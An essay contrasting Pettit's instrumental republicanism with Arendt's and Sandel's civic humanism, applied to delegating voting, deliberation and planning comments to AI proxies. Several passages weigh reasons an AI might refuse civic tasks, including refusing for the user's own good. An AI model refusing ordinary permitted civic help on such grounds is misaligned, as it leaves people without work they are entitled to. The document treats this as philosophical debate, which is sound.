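# Instrumental republicanism, civic humanism and the delegation of civic functions to AI

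## What is at issue when a citizen hands a civic task to an AI?

Instrumental republicanism and civic humanism are two views in political philosophy about why citizens should take part in governing themselves. Instrumental republicans, chiefly the philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner, value participation because it keeps people free from the unchecked power of others. Civic humanists, a label that commentators usually give to Hannah Arendt and Michael Sandel, hold that sharing in self-government is part of what makes a human life good. The two camps have long argued over how to read Machiavelli and how much a state may ask of its citizens. Their disagreement now also bears on AI systems, which can study a ballot for a voter and write to the council in her name. Several authors have proposed that these systems should vote for her too. If an AI should ever decline such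 a task, its reasons may differ depending on which view is right.

A civic function is a task that a person performs as a member of a self-governing public, such as voting, deliberating, commenting on a proposal, serving on a jury or holding office. Renewing a passport involves the state but is not a civic function, because it plays no part in governing. Delegation means letting another agent perform a civic function in one's place. A voter delegates if she gives her brother a blank ballot to fill in, but not if she reads a newspaper's election guide and then marks the ballot herself. An AI delegate is a system that speaks, deliberates or votes for a particular citizen. Researchers also call it a digital twin when they build it from that citizen's own data, as in the thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026).

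An AI refuses when it openly declines all or part of a requested task and leaves the user free to do it another way. Writing a deliberately weak letter and passing it off as a good one would be sabotage. Refusals are often partial. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT in September 2026. The chatbot declined to tell him how to vote but offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Johnson recalled that it had earlier answered only that it couldn't help.

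### What a citizen can hand over

A citizen can hand over the job of gathering information, voicing a view, or making the decision itself. These can be delegated separately. She may ask a friend to read up on the candidates, then decide for herself how to vote. She may have a lawyer put her own objection to a road scheme into words. Or she may let the friend choose which candidate she votes for.

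The boundaries between these tasks are blurry, though, especially the one between information and decision. For Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), a reporter asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude about a campaign finance measure on the California ballot. The answer contained plenty of useful information and summed up the measure as giving candidates more funding choices. The reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought it was really about the influence of big money in politics. A voter who lets an AI settle what a measure is about has delegated a good part of the decision, even if the voter still marks the ballot.

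### Four test cases

In the advice case, a voter asks an AI to explain a ballot measure and compare it with her stated views. She hands over the information gathering but keeps the vote, so this appears to be help rather than delegation. It is the most common of the four cases. According to Pew Research Center figures reported by NPR, about half of American adults use AI chatbots, and 42 percent of those users search for information with them. Marketplace's reporter found that popular chatbots will not recommend a candidate, but NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes some that produced lists of candidates to support.

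Accuracy is a separate problem. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put real voters' questions to seven major chatbots, and in its October 2026 data 13.9 percent of the answers about how and when to vote were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9 percent, the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Anthropic, whose Claude did badly, objected that the testers had worked partly through an API, where some safeguards may have been off. The testers replied that they had compared it with the web version and found similar results. Such errors are a reason for any AI to be careful with election questions, whatever one thinks of Pettit or Arendt, but better software would remove that reason.

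One issue is voice, as when a resident has an AI write a planning comment and submit it in her name. The objection to the block of flats may be entirely hers, while the words, and perhaps some of the arguments, come from the AI. *AI In Planning Casework* (Haycock, 2026), a note from the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that several tools for this are already on the British market. The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals and national infrastructure cases in England, does not forbid AI-written evidence. Since September 2026 it has asked parties, in its guidance, to state what the AI did and what checks they made, and they must take responsibility for accuracy.

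VOICE can burden other people. The Estonian municipality of Põhja-Pärnumaa was handling plans for wind farms when it began to receive very long AI-generated submissions. Its head, Madis Koit, explained in ERR News' *Courts, local government being inundated with sometimes comedic AI-generated submissions* that officials must respond to people's opinions before they can proceed, so hundreds of AI-generated questions bring other work to a halt. Haycock sees a similar influx in England, though he grants that AI lets some people take part who otherwise would not have.

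In PROXY, a citizen authorises an AI to vote on all local ballots and to consult her only when it is unsure. She hands over the decision and most of the information-gathering, and on many questions she may never learn that there was a vote.

An office-holder can also delegate, as when a juror or councillor lets an AI decide the matter before them. The decision affects someone else, such as a defendant or a family that wants to build, and the office-holder had the power to make it on the public's behalf. *How Artificial Intelligence Is Rewiring Democracy* recounts that a 2024 candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, pledged to leave every decision to an AI and came fourth with 3 percent of the vote. Governments that bring AI into official decisions have usually promised it a more limited role. The British government is testing a tool with the councils of Barnet, Camden and Dorset that gives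 planning officers an initial assessment of householder applications. Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England’s planning system* notes that a qualified officer will review and approve every one. The tool is only helping if the officer really reviews the assessments, because an officer who approves them unread has in effect delegated the decision.

### The proposal for personal political proxies

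PROXY has serious advocates. The security technologist Bruce Schneier raised the idea in Schneier on Security's *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023), which describes a hypothetical pocket device that has information about its owner's views and continually votes in her name. He and the data scientist Nathan Sanders develop the idea in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*.

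They start from the observation that representative democracy is already a workaround. Citizens lack the time to attend to every law and could not all fit into the chamber, so they elect somebody. One vote covers immigration, taxes and health care together, and the winner claims a mandate for all of them. Ballot measures allow only yes or no, and a popular idea that fails because of clumsy wording may have to wait years for another try.

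The proxy would learn a citizen's preferences from her voting history and her conversations with it. It would need to consult her on a new question only when her past behaviour does not clearly indicate her position. It could also guess her answer and check the guess with her, so that both learn how far to rely on its guesses. Each citizen would choose how often her proxy contacts her.

Schneier and Sanders expect an AI proxy to save citizens time, since nobody can read dense guides to hundreds of measures. It should also raise turnout, especially among poorer and less motivated citizens, who vote less now, and give a say to people who are always outvoted in their district. Government would become more responsive, because officials could consult the public continuously and offer a full range of options. In the boldest version, millions of proxies debate legislation and then vote on it. *Habermolt*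 (2026) takes up the related idea of delegating deliberation to AI representatives. Schneier and Sanders consider voting on a citizen's behalf far more speculative than helping her vote, and they argue that the whole idea depends on trust. A proxy is worthless if it misreads its owner's views, favours those of the company that built it, or is hacked.

The argument from time seems to me to understate what is at stake for many people, who would not vote at all without a proxy.

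For citizens who would not otherwise vote, the fair comparison is between a proxy and an unmarked ballot. The argument for proxies based on turnout is weaker. A proxy increases the number of votes cast, but whether more people take part depends on what counts as taking part.

Lavi (2025) also defends the idea in *One Person, One Bot*. She would give every citizen an AI agent that votes on every bill, and the citizen would decide how much freedom to give it and when to step in. She compares this to hiring a lawyer. Lavi usefully separates worries about technology that is not yet good enough from worries that would remain if it worked perfectly. Among the latter she lists populism, privacy and power, but not the possibility that citizens might lose something simply by no longer voting themselves.

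Schneier and Sanders call this the most foundational concern. They argue that people form their political preferences through education, discussion and debate, so citizens who leave the debate to proxies may lose their own convictions, and policy may get worse in the long run. They also say that Aristotle saw democracy as a form of self-actualisation, but he ranked democracy among the corrupt constitutions, and his claim was about political life in general. Unlike the fear of worse policy, the appeal to Aristotle would stand even if delegation led to excellent policy.

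### Two answers, and the terms they use

Philosophers describe that difference by saying that a thing has instrumental value when it is good as a means to something else, and intrinsic value when it is good for its own sake. Exercise, for example, has instrumental value because it promotes health. If someone asks why it is good to help people in need, the answer may be that it meets their needs, and then that this pleases them, until one can only reply that it just is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses much the same chain of questions. Many things have both kinds of value. People cook in order to eat, but some would miss cooking if they never had to do it.

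For instrumental republicans, participation is a means to freedom from domination. A person is dominated when someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices, even if that power is never used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains that, on this view, citizens are free when laws, institutions and norms keep power in check, not because they are active or public-spirited. Active citizens help to create such institutions and keep them reliable. Voting is therefore a safeguard that everyone needs, even though few people want it for its own sake. An AI would have reason to refuse a civic task when handing it over would weaken citizens' protection from domination.

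Civic humanists think active citizenship is part of a flourishing life. The idea has roots in Aristotle and the Greek city-state, and Arendt and Sandel each give it a modern form. A person who delegates civic tasks is like someone who sends a friend on holiday in her place. She misses the holiday even if the trip goes well. On this view, an AI would have reason to refuse because the user would lose what made the activity worth doing. Civic humanists can agree that participation also protects people, but they deny that protection is its only value.

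Critics answer that this is perfectionism and does not suit large modern societies whose members disagree about how to live. Perfectionism is the view that some activities make a person's life better whether or not the person wants them. In politics, it is also the view that institutions may promote those activities for that reason. A city acts on a perfectionist ground if it subsidises its orchestra because music enriches people's lives, even the lives of those who would rather have the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) points out that perfectionists need not believe in a single best life and can accept many good and very different ones.

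Paternalism is overriding or working around a person's choice for that person's own good. Standard examples are laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets and a husband who hides sleeping pills from his depressed wife. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* sets three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, she has not consented, and the only motive is her own welfare, interests or values. People often confuse paternalism with perfectionism, but either can occur alone. The orchestra subsidy is perfectionist but forces nobody to attend a concert. A helmet law can be paternalistic without being perfectionist if it is justified only by the rider's own wish to stay alive.

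### Why the reason for refusing matters

Two AI systems could both refuse PROXY for different reasons. One refuses because the company that runs the proxies could sway millions of votes and nobody could check it. The other refuses because people should vote for themselves. They behave identically on this request, and a user might not care which one she had.

Instrumental republicanism and civic humanism disagree about VOICE, the case in which an AI writes a resident's comment to the council. Suppose the comment is accurate, the resident has read and signed it, and it gives the AI's maker no hold over the council. Instrumental republicans, who worry about unchecked power, would have little reason to object. Civic humanists, who value taking part for its own sake, might still object, since the resident has skipped the work of making her own case to her neighbours. The reason for refusing therefore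 determines which tasks an AI turns down, and a broader reason will rule out more requests that look harmless.

The reason for objecting to delegation also determines whether the objection holds when circumstances change. Engineers might make the proxy safe, so that the citizen owns it, independent auditors inspect it, and she can overrule it at any moment. If that removes the danger, an objection based on the danger no longer applies. An objection based on the good of taking part still does, because a safer proxy doesn't let her take part, just as better recordings don't let anyone play the piano. But this objection is weaker for a resident who would never have commented without the machine. She gives up little by using it, and may even go on to attend the hearing.

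An AI might refuse a civic task for the user's own sake or for the sake of others. If it refuses for her own good, she can fairly reply that her good is her own business. This charge of paternalism needs an answer, but it may not succeed, because an open refusal leaves her free to do the task another way and so may not interfere with her liberty at all. If the AI refuses for the sake of the defendant in OFFICE, or of the Estonians whose business waited while officials answered a chatbot's questions, her consent cannot settle the matter, because she is not the only one affected. Both views can support both kinds of reason, since domination threatens the user as well as her neighbours, and a citizen who withdraws from public argument leaves those neighbours with one fewer person to argue with.

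## Why does Pettit value participation as a protection and not for itself?

Pettit starts with an account of freedom and works out from it what citizens must do to stay free. He developed the account in *Republicanism* (1997), revised it in *On the People's Terms* (2012), and restated it in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), a draft for a colloquium at New York University. In the draft, he replies to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the deeper wrong is ranking below another person. Pettit takes his vocabulary from Rome, where a slave, or *servus*, lived at the will of a master, or *dominus*, and a free person, or *liber*, had no master.

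### What it takes to dominate someone

Suppose an employee can speak for the government at election time, speak against it or keep quiet. Another agent interferes with her choice by removing one of these options, replacing it, misrepresenting it to her, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Gagging her removes an option, and so does fixing the agenda of a meeting so that her question never comes up. A penalty replaces the option of speaking out with a different one, such as speaking out and losing her job. Lies and manipulation misrepresent her options.

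Her employer dominates the choice if he can interfere in it at will, or nearly so. Even if he lets her say whatever she likes, she speaks with his permission, which he could withdraw. Pettit calls such power arbitrary or, since 2012, more often uncontrolled, meaning that nothing effectively checks it. If the words also meant that the power was wicked or undeserved, nobody could tell whether the employee was free without first settling what justice requires.

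Domination does not depend on what the weaker party feels. If the employee learns only after leaving the firm that her boss could have sacked her for her opinions, she was still, on Pettit's view, less than free while she worked there. The boss does have to know about his power, because he cannot interfere at will if he is unaware that he could. Somebody must also actually hold the power. A tenant whose landlord can evict her on a whim is under his power today, while a tenant with a secure lease faces only the possibility that somebody will one day acquire such power. Both should worry in proportion to the risk, but the first tenant can also complain that she is already under somebody's power.

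Many people can interfere with some of our choices, often without doing much harm. For Pettit, dominating a choice becomes dominating a person when it extends to the basic liberties, the choices people need to do well in their society. His examples include running one's own affairs, speaking and associating with others, moving house and making contracts. The law has to define these liberties so that everybody can exercise them at the same time, and the list changes with technology and culture.

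Since nobody can have perfect security, Pettit proposes the eyeball test as a standard for how much is enough. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to each other because of the other's power to interfere. A shy person who stares at the floor despite having every legal protection still passes the test, while a slave brave enough to outstare his master fails it. The law need not supply all of the protection, because a rich man may hold back from bullying his neighbours if he knows they would shun him. The test leaves room for dispute, since two people could agree on every fact about a workplace and still disagree about whether its staff have good reason to fear the boss.

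### The kind master and the cupboard key

The argument for this idea of freedom relies heavily on one old example, in which a well-meaning master leaves his slaves alone. If freedom were simply the absence of interference, these slaves would be largely free, and freer than the slaves of a brutal owner. A slave could also become freer by learning to humour his master's moods. The entry on republicanism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that such a slave is better off than before, but the master can take the improvement back whenever he likes.

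Pettit also uses the case of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Nineteenth-century law gives her husband Torvald enormous power over her, but he dotes on her and forbids her little except macaroons. In *A dialogue on republicanism* (Mantzavinos, 2021), Pettit explains that Nora escapes interference through luck and lacks the status of a free woman. Mantzavinos wrote Pettit's lines, and Pettit read and approved them. Nora would not become free if Torvald were kinder, but she might if a law took away his power over her.

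Some critics think the example shows only that the slave's good treatment is insecure. He lacks assurance that the master will go on leaving him alone, and anyone who values non-interference can value that assurance too. Pettit answers that a master with an exceptionally steady good temper would provide the assurance and still be a master. He thinks the slave has a complaint even when the risk of interference is close to zero, because the slave still needs permission. This answer will persuade only readers who agree, which excludes those who care only about how likely interference is.

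Interference without domination is also possible. In *On the People's Terms*, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. When she pleads for it that night, he refuses. He interferes by removing an option, but he does so on her instructions. Elsewhere, Pettit states the principle that a hindrance subject to a person's own will does not reduce her freedom. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) points out that the same refusal would be domination if Bob kept the key because Andrea annoyed him, or because he had decided that drinking was bad for her.

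The test is therefore who controls the power, and good results for the weaker party are not enough. Pettit's early work left some doubt about this because it described acceptable interference as interference that tracks the interests of the people affected. McBride (2015), in *Freedom as non-domination*, thinks Pettit's 2012 book gave a much larger role to something like collective self-rule, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia treats the change from "arbitrary" to "uncontrolled" as a clearer choice of words. The difference between tracking interests and being controlled matters for participation, because a well-informed official might track people's interests without ever hearing from them, but they cannot control him unless they have some way to act on him.

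### Private power and public power

Pettit calls domination by other people *dominium* and domination by the state *imperium*. Husbands, employers, companies and prison wardens can hold unchecked power over others, and he thinks removing it requires law. Divorce law lets a wife leave, and employment law can stop a boss from sacking people for their opinions. Welfare payments help too, because a person with no other income may have to accept whatever terms a richer one offers. Pettit compares protective laws to antibodies, which make a person immune by being in her blood, whether or not she knows they are there.

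A state strong enough to do all this could dominate everybody, even if it were kind, just as a kind master still dominates. The eighteenth-century writer Joseph Priestley argued that a power able to make the lightly governed American colonies pay one penny could also make them pay their last. When a lightly governed colony wins its independence, the new government may well pass more laws than the empire had. If freedom were non-interference, independence would in that case make the colonists less free, which few people would believe.

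So the state's relationship to its citizens has to be roughly like Bob's to Andrea. The comparison is imperfect because Andrea alone gives Bob orders, whereas citizens disagree about what the state should do and it cannot obey them all. A citizen with a larger share of control than the others would dominate them. Pettit therefore argues that state coercion does not dominate people insofar as they have "an equally shared form of control over those in power".

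In the 2026 draft, Pettit works out what citizens would have to control. A state might stop people from leaving, single some of them out for bad treatment, or impose whatever laws it liked on everyone. A constitutional right to leave protects against the first of these. General laws, independent judges and a division of government into bodies that check one another make it harder to single people out. But a government that respected all these limits could still impose an unwanted law on the whole population, and Pettit turns to democracy to guard against this.

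Some decisions will still go against each citizen. Suppose the authorities decide to build a prison behind a woman's house. Pettit asks whether the system gives her good reason to see the decision as tough luck, meaning that proper procedure would have produced it even if nobody in authority wished her ill. She can see it that way and still fight the prison. A resident whose district gets every prison because officials can safely ignore its voters has no good reason to see the decision as tough luck.

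### Elections and contestation

Popular control has an electoral part and a contestatory part. In elections, citizens choose who makes the laws, and they or their representatives can also monitor appointed officials. Elections are not enough on their own, because a majority can outvote the same minority every time, and a vote every few years gives people little control over the many decisions that agencies make in between.

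Contestation lets citizens challenge a particular decision in the courts, in the media or on the streets, and get a hearing that can change it. The Stanford entry, following Pettit, explains that officials must give reasons open to public debate, that everyone must have an equal opportunity to object, and that impartial bodies must exist to hear the objections. The woman with the prison behind her house needs to learn why the planners chose the site and to reach somebody who can make them reconsider. Republicans disagree about whether these bodies should include courts with strong powers to review legislation.

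Some readers of *Republicanism* found its picture of democracy elitist. In a review of *On the People's Terms*, Roussin (2013) observes that Pettit answered them by stressing an active "contestatory citizenry", without making the will of the majority supreme. These citizens defend their freedom in many ways, and acting together as one people is only one of them. They vote and protest, and they may break the law openly or, in extreme cases, revolt. A government stays under control partly because it wants to avoid provoking them.

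A people with that much power may itself be a danger. Simpson imagines three masters who all wish a slave well. None can overpower the slave alone, but any two could together. Simpson argues that the slave can still do as he likes only because the masters jointly allow it, and that citizens who can together resist a government could also together crush any one of them. Lovett and Pettit defended the theory against Simpson in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, and Pettit answers the objection again in the 2026 draft. He replies that a crowd dominates someone only if its members know that the others would back them, as the hostile customers in a racist café might. He argues that citizens have ready-made ways of acting together against a government, such as elections, but none for persecuting an individual. Similarly, drivers can avoid collisions by all following the rules of the road, but this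 does not enable them to organise an attack on cyclists.

The reply is convincing for a country with sound procedures and a decent public. It does not apply where a majority has an established way of persecuting a minority, but Pettit could agree that people there are unfree.

### Why participation is a means

McBride reports that Pettit, on page 8 of *Republicanism*, emphasises freedom as independence rather than freedom as political participation. Later in the book, Pettit writes that people are safe from arbitrary interference "from the moment that the institutions are in place". A citizen who takes no part in politics can therefore be just as free as an activist, provided that enough other people keep the institutions working. If everyone left that work to others, the institutions would decay and everyone would be worse off.

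The word "instrumental" fits what citizens do, such as voting and complaining, better than it fits popular control itself. Goldwater, discussing Pettit's dispute with defenders of freedom as non-interference, points out that Pettit takes the link between republican government and freedom to be conceptual. In his view, people who live under a state they do not control are unfree by definition, however well it treats them, so no benevolent substitute for popular control could leave them free. Voting and complaining are ways of exercising and maintaining that control, and a society might manage with less of them or with other methods.

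According to McBride, Pettit resists the further claim that an active civic life is good in itself for two reasons. He rejects the "populist" view that freedom consists in taking part in collective self-rule, and the perfectionist view that the active citizen's life is the best life for anyone. He wants a political ideal that people have reason to accept whatever else they care about. For example, a beekeeper and a party organiser may want very different lives, but neither can live as she chooses if somebody else can stop her at will.

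### The turn away from Aristotle

When scholars rediscovered the republican tradition in the second half of the twentieth century, the civic humanist reading, associated with Arendt and the historians J. G. A. Pocock and Paul Rahe, was dominant. Skinner in 1984, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in 1988 and Pettit in 1989 began to argue that republicans had valued participation and civic virtue as means of keeping political liberty. Those who developed this reading traced the tradition to Roman law, which divided people sharply into free citizens and slaves, rather than to Aristotle.

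Pettit says that Skinner's work, including the 1980s articles on Machiavelli, deeply influenced him. He took some years to settle on a name for his own ideal. In a 1990 book on criminal justice, he and John Braithwaite called it "dominion". By 1996 he was calling a reworked version "antipower", and in 1997 he called it "non-domination".

The new reading rested on the historical claim that it fitted the classical texts better, but it also made republicanism more usable. Pettit (1993) describes how early liberals had cast republicanism as a philosophy for small self-governing communities, with a nostalgic obsession with virtue and participation. If participation is only a means, a republican can avoid that charge and ask people to vote without telling them that politics is the best part of life. This is why Pettit could call his republicanism "compatible with modern pluralistic forms of society".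 The change also reduced the tradition's elitism. Some people will always be better at politics than others, so they would have more of the human good if it were political excellence, whereas everyone can equally enjoy not having a master.

These advantages don't show what Machiavelli meant, which historians still argue about. They also have a drawback, because a republicanism that aims only to protect freedom looks a lot like liberalism. John Rawls, the most influential liberal philosopher of the last century, saw no fundamental opposition between his own theory and this kind of republicanism. Pettit's main answer is again the example of the kind master. Unlike a liberal who equates freedom with non-interference, a republican can say that the master's slaves are unfree.

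### Are good institutions enough?

Pettit's writings differ on how much ordinary citizens must do. In the 2026 draft he says laws are necessary and sufficient to stop citizens from dominating one another, whether or not anyone appreciates them, though he adds in a note that they may work better if people do. In *Republicanism* he had held that reliable freedom also needs social norms, so that people respect one another's liberties without thinking about it. Citizens need more than laws to control a government. The lunch companions in Mantzavinos's dialogue settle on a mixed constitution, which divides power among several bodies, together with "eternal vigilance" by the citizens.

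The vigilance Pettit describes in *On the People's Terms* is fairly manageable because nobody has to watch everything. Different groups look after the causes that concern them and defend these as matters of common interest. Tenants might monitor housing policy, for example, while anglers watch the rivers. Pettit thinks this habit is still a virtue because people have to overcome apathy to practise it. He calls it "a motivated variety of virtue" because their own interests help to sustain it.

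Costa (2023), in *Civic virtue in non-ideal republics*, thinks this requires too little. Both laws and social norms can give some people arbitrary power over others, for instance when employers, jurors and bank staff share the same prejudice. It is hard to see how norms alone could correct bad norms, because somebody has to notice the problem, assess it and act against the prevailing opinion, often at considerable personal sacrifice. The campaigners for women's suffrage and for civil rights in the United States needed far more courage and perseverance than self-interest would sustain. Costa borrows the philosopher Philippa Foot's idea that virtues correct for things people find difficult, as courage corrects for fear. Civic virtue corrects for the complexity of politics and the time it takes. Its main task is therefore to change institutions that leave people unprotected, and keeping a republic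 stable comes second.

Costa's historical examples are strong evidence that good institutions do not maintain and extend themselves, but weaker evidence that most citizens must be heroic, which she does not claim. She says that people who give priority to other things can be good enough citizens if they support the right causes when called upon. She also denies that her view is perfectionist, because it values civic virtue for combating domination and leaves people to decide what makes their own lives worthwhile. She disagrees with Pettit about how much virtue freedom needs and how far interest can replace it.

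Simpson thinks Pettit cannot consistently let freedom depend on virtue at all. If a woman is free only because her neighbours are virtuous, she depends on their goodwill, as the slave depends on his master's. Pettit writes that freedom requires independence even from "the goodwill of others". Simpson believes freedom needs civic virtue, so he concludes that Pettit has defined freedom wrongly.

Pettit has an answer, at least for vigilance against the state. The slave relies on the restraint of the man who can hurt him. A citizen who relies on journalists and litigants to keep ministers in check is not in the journalists' power in the same way, since no single one of them can withdraw her protection. They might all grow tired and stop, but until then she faces a risk of domination and not domination itself. If enough of them did stop, the ministers would gain uncontrolled power over her, and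 she would then be unfree even if they never used it.

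## Why do Arendt and Sandel hold self-government to be good in itself?

For Pettit, a woman who never votes can be as free as her activist neighbour. Arendt and Sandel think she is still missing something. Liggett (2013) groups them for this reason, as readers of the republican tradition who value political action and civic virtue for their own sake. Arendt reaches this view from what happens when people speak and act in front of one another, and Sandel from what a community needs in order to govern itself.

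### Labour, work and action

Arendt gave her fullest account of politics in *The Human Condition* (1958), which divides the active life into labour, work and action. Labour keeps people alive and has to be repeated, as when a family eats a meal and is hungry again a few hours later. Arendt finds some joy in this rhythm, but people labour for the sake of the life it sustains.

Work produces things that last, such as a table or a house, and its good lies in the result. A carpenter stops when the table is finished, and if a machine made an equally good table, the customer would lose nothing.

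Action is beginning something among other people by word or deed. Suppose a tenant proposes at a meeting that the whole block withhold its rent. Her neighbours may join her, laugh at her, or turn the idea into a campaign about something else. She can't predict what they will do, and she can't take the proposal back. Arendt thinks action hardly ever achieves the actor's purpose, because it runs into so many other people's intentions. Anyone who valued action for its results, as a carpenter values his work for the finished product, would have to call it a very poor way of getting them.

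According to Arendt, philosophers since Plato have tried to remove this uncertainty by making politics more like work, where one person knows what should be done and gives the orders, and everybody else carries them out. This may well produce better-planned cities, but people who only carry out orders no longer begin anything, so on her account this arrangement abolishes action.

Arendt compares action to the performing arts. In "What Is Freedom?", collected in *Between Past and Future* (1961), she recalls that the Greeks likened politics to flute-playing and dancing, where the accomplishment lies in the performance and no object remains afterwards. For her, the good of action therefore lies mainly in the doing. Results still matter to her in one respect, because a lasting republic gives later generations somewhere to act. She admired the American founders for leaving a constitution that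 outlived them.

### Showing who one is

Action depends on what Arendt calls plurality, the fact that "men, not Man, live on the earth and inhabit the world". People are alike enough to understand each other and different enough to need to explain themselves. If everyone were identical, signals would be enough to communicate their wants, and they would not need speech.

Arendt distinguishes what a person is from who she is. A tenant may be a nurse, a mother of two and a good organiser, but other people are these things too. Her words and actions reveal who she is, usually more clearly to others than to herself. She can't control what they reveal as she might control her appearance. Who she is becomes clear only over time, as the story of her life takes shape, and somebody else generally has to tell that story.

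This good comes from taking part, and it belongs to the person who takes part. If the landlord lowers the rent after a lawyer's letter, the tenant gets what she wanted, but her neighbours have learnt nothing about her. Arendt says that most words and deeds are about something in the world that the speakers care about, and that they reveal the speaker in passing. On this account, the tenant stands up at a meeting because of the rent, not to express herself.

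That qualification helps with the worry that Arendt's politics has no content. She wanted to leave most economic and social matters to administrators, and at a conference in Toronto in 1972 her friend the novelist Mary McCarthy asked what people were then supposed to talk about in public. Arendt answered that many questions have two sides. She thought that whether everyone should have decent housing is not a matter for debate, but whether that housing must also be racially integrated is a political question. Her answer is only partly satisfying, because people do disagree about how much housing the public owes to whom, and a tenants' meeting would have little left to discuss if experts settled everything about rents. However, her account of why acting is good doesn't depend on her line between administration and politics, and it is more convincing without it.

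### Public freedom and public happiness

In "What Is Freedom?", Arendt argues that people first learn what freedom is by dealing with one another. They may have the gift for freedom all the time, as a musician has a skill even when not playing, but they are free only while they act, "for to be free and to act are the same". Most people instead think of freedom as something they have, such as a set of options or an uncoerced will. Arendt thinks philosophers came to locate freedom in the will because they had given up on politics. The Stoic Epictetus, for example, could tell himself that he was free inside even though he was a slave.

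Arendt distinguishes freedom from getting one's way, because a person who controls everything that happens has no equals, only subjects or instruments. She writes, "If men wish to be free, it is precisely sovereignty they must renounce." Pettit wants each citizen to have an equal share of control, while Arendt thinks people who wish for control misunderstand what freedom is.

Arendt's disagreement with Pettit is clearer in *On Revolution* (1963), where she separates liberation from freedom. Liberation removes a tyrant, a master or crushing poverty, and civil rights then keep the oppressor away. Political freedom, she says, means the right to be "a participator in government", or it means nothing. Pettit considers a slave free once the law reliably ends his master's power over him. For Arendt, the law has liberated him, and he can now become free by joining others in public affairs.

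Arendt's best historical evidence is the talk of "public happiness" in eighteenth-century America. She argues that colonists went to their town assemblies partly out of duty and to look after their interests, but above all because they enjoyed discussing and deciding. John Adams, later the second president, thought that people wanted others to see and approve of them, and that being overlooked was one of the miseries of the poor. His views are good evidence of what ambitious lawyers enjoyed, but weaker evidence of what ordinary farmers did. Nothing that a few founders wrote can show that everybody needs this pleasure.

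Arendt thinks the Americans then lost what they had found. The Constitution gave elected representatives a place to debate and decide, but gave ordinary citizens only a vote. Thomas Jefferson saw the problem late in life and proposed dividing the counties into small wards where everyone could take part. Arendt saw similar spaces in the councils that sprang up during revolutions, from Paris in 1871 to Budapest in 1956. None lasted long, so they are better evidence that people want to govern themselves than that a large country can be run this way.

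Arendt's complaint about representation bears directly on delegation. She argues that an agent can represent a citizen's interests and look after the citizen's welfare, but cannot represent the citizen's actions or opinions. If an agent acts in a citizen's place, the action is the agent's. Opinions can't be represented because people form them in open discussion. Before people have argued a question through, they have moods and interests but no finished opinion for an agent to represent.

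### Thinking from where other people stand

Arendt's account of political judgement draws on Immanuel Kant, who wrote that someone judging whether a thing is beautiful should consider how it would look from the standpoint of others. In "Truth and Politics" (1967), she applies this idea to forming opinions. Arendt holds that a citizen thinking about an issue calls to mind the positions of people who are absent, and that the more positions she can take into account, the better her opinion will be.

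In lectures on moral philosophy, Arendt gives the example of looking at a slum dwelling and trying to imagine how she would feel if she had to live there. The residents may feel quite differently, because years of hopelessness may have dulled their sense of how bad the place is, and she isn't bound to adopt their view. She is thinking for herself from their position, not counting opinions or sharing the residents' feelings.

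An impartial opinion is better than a narrow one, so the result of judging has value. But Arendt doesn't think one person can simply pass a finished opinion to another, as a surveyor can report the height of a hill. An opinion has to persuade, whereas facts compel agreement from anyone who understands them. Someone who adopts an opinion's conclusion without having considered the other positions hasn't judged anything.

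It is less clear whether Arendt sees judging as a way of taking part. In her essays of the 1960s, citizens exercise judgement when they must decide what to do together. In her 1970 lectures on Kant, published after her death, the best judge is the spectator, who sees the whole event because he has no role in it. She died in 1975, before writing the book on judging that might have reconciled these accounts. Someone who stays at home and thinks hard about public questions therefore has some of what Arendt values, but hasn't acted or revealed to others who they are.

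### Sandel and the procedural republic

In *Democracy's Discontent* (1996), Sandel, a Harvard political philosopher, begins by observing that Americans had become richer, won the Cold War and extended justice to more people, yet felt they had little say in how they were governed. He partly blames this feeling on the country's public philosophy, the assumptions about citizenship and freedom underlying its institutions.

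Sandel uses the term "procedural republic" for a state whose government tries to stay neutral between its citizens' moral and religious views, and gives them a framework of rights within which each can choose her own ends. On this view, freedom is the capacity to choose. Sandel finds this assumption on both sides of American politics. Conservatives who oppose taxing the rich to pay for welfare say that such taxes override people's choices about their own money, and supporters of welfare say that people in desperate poverty can't really choose.

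Sandel contrasts this with an older republican idea that "liberty depends on sharing in self-government", which means "deliberating with fellow citizens about the common good" and helping to decide what becomes of the community. A liberal would have no objection to someone choosing to do this as a hobby, but Sandel thinks it requires more than a choice, because people can't do it well unless they know about public affairs, feel that they belong to the community, and care about the whole.

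Sandel (2000), in *The Politics of Public Identity*, illustrates the difference with arguments about the economy. Jefferson opposed large factories, whether or not they would make the country richer, because he thought that crowds of workers without property would make bad citizens. Early in the twentieth century, the reformer Louis Brandeis wanted to break up the big trusts because he feared that they would overpower democratic government and wear down their workers' ability to think and act as citizens. By 1938, Thurman Arnold, who ran the government's campaign against monopolies, was defending it as a way to protect consumers rather than citizens, citing the price of pork chops.

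Robert Kennedy is Sandel's most telling case because he was dealing with people who badly needed money. In *Democracy's Discontent*, Sandel reports that Kennedy considered welfare payments and a guaranteed income inadequate because they might relieve poverty but would not equip anyone to share in governing. Unlike an adequate income, a share in self-rule is not something that somebody else can deliver.

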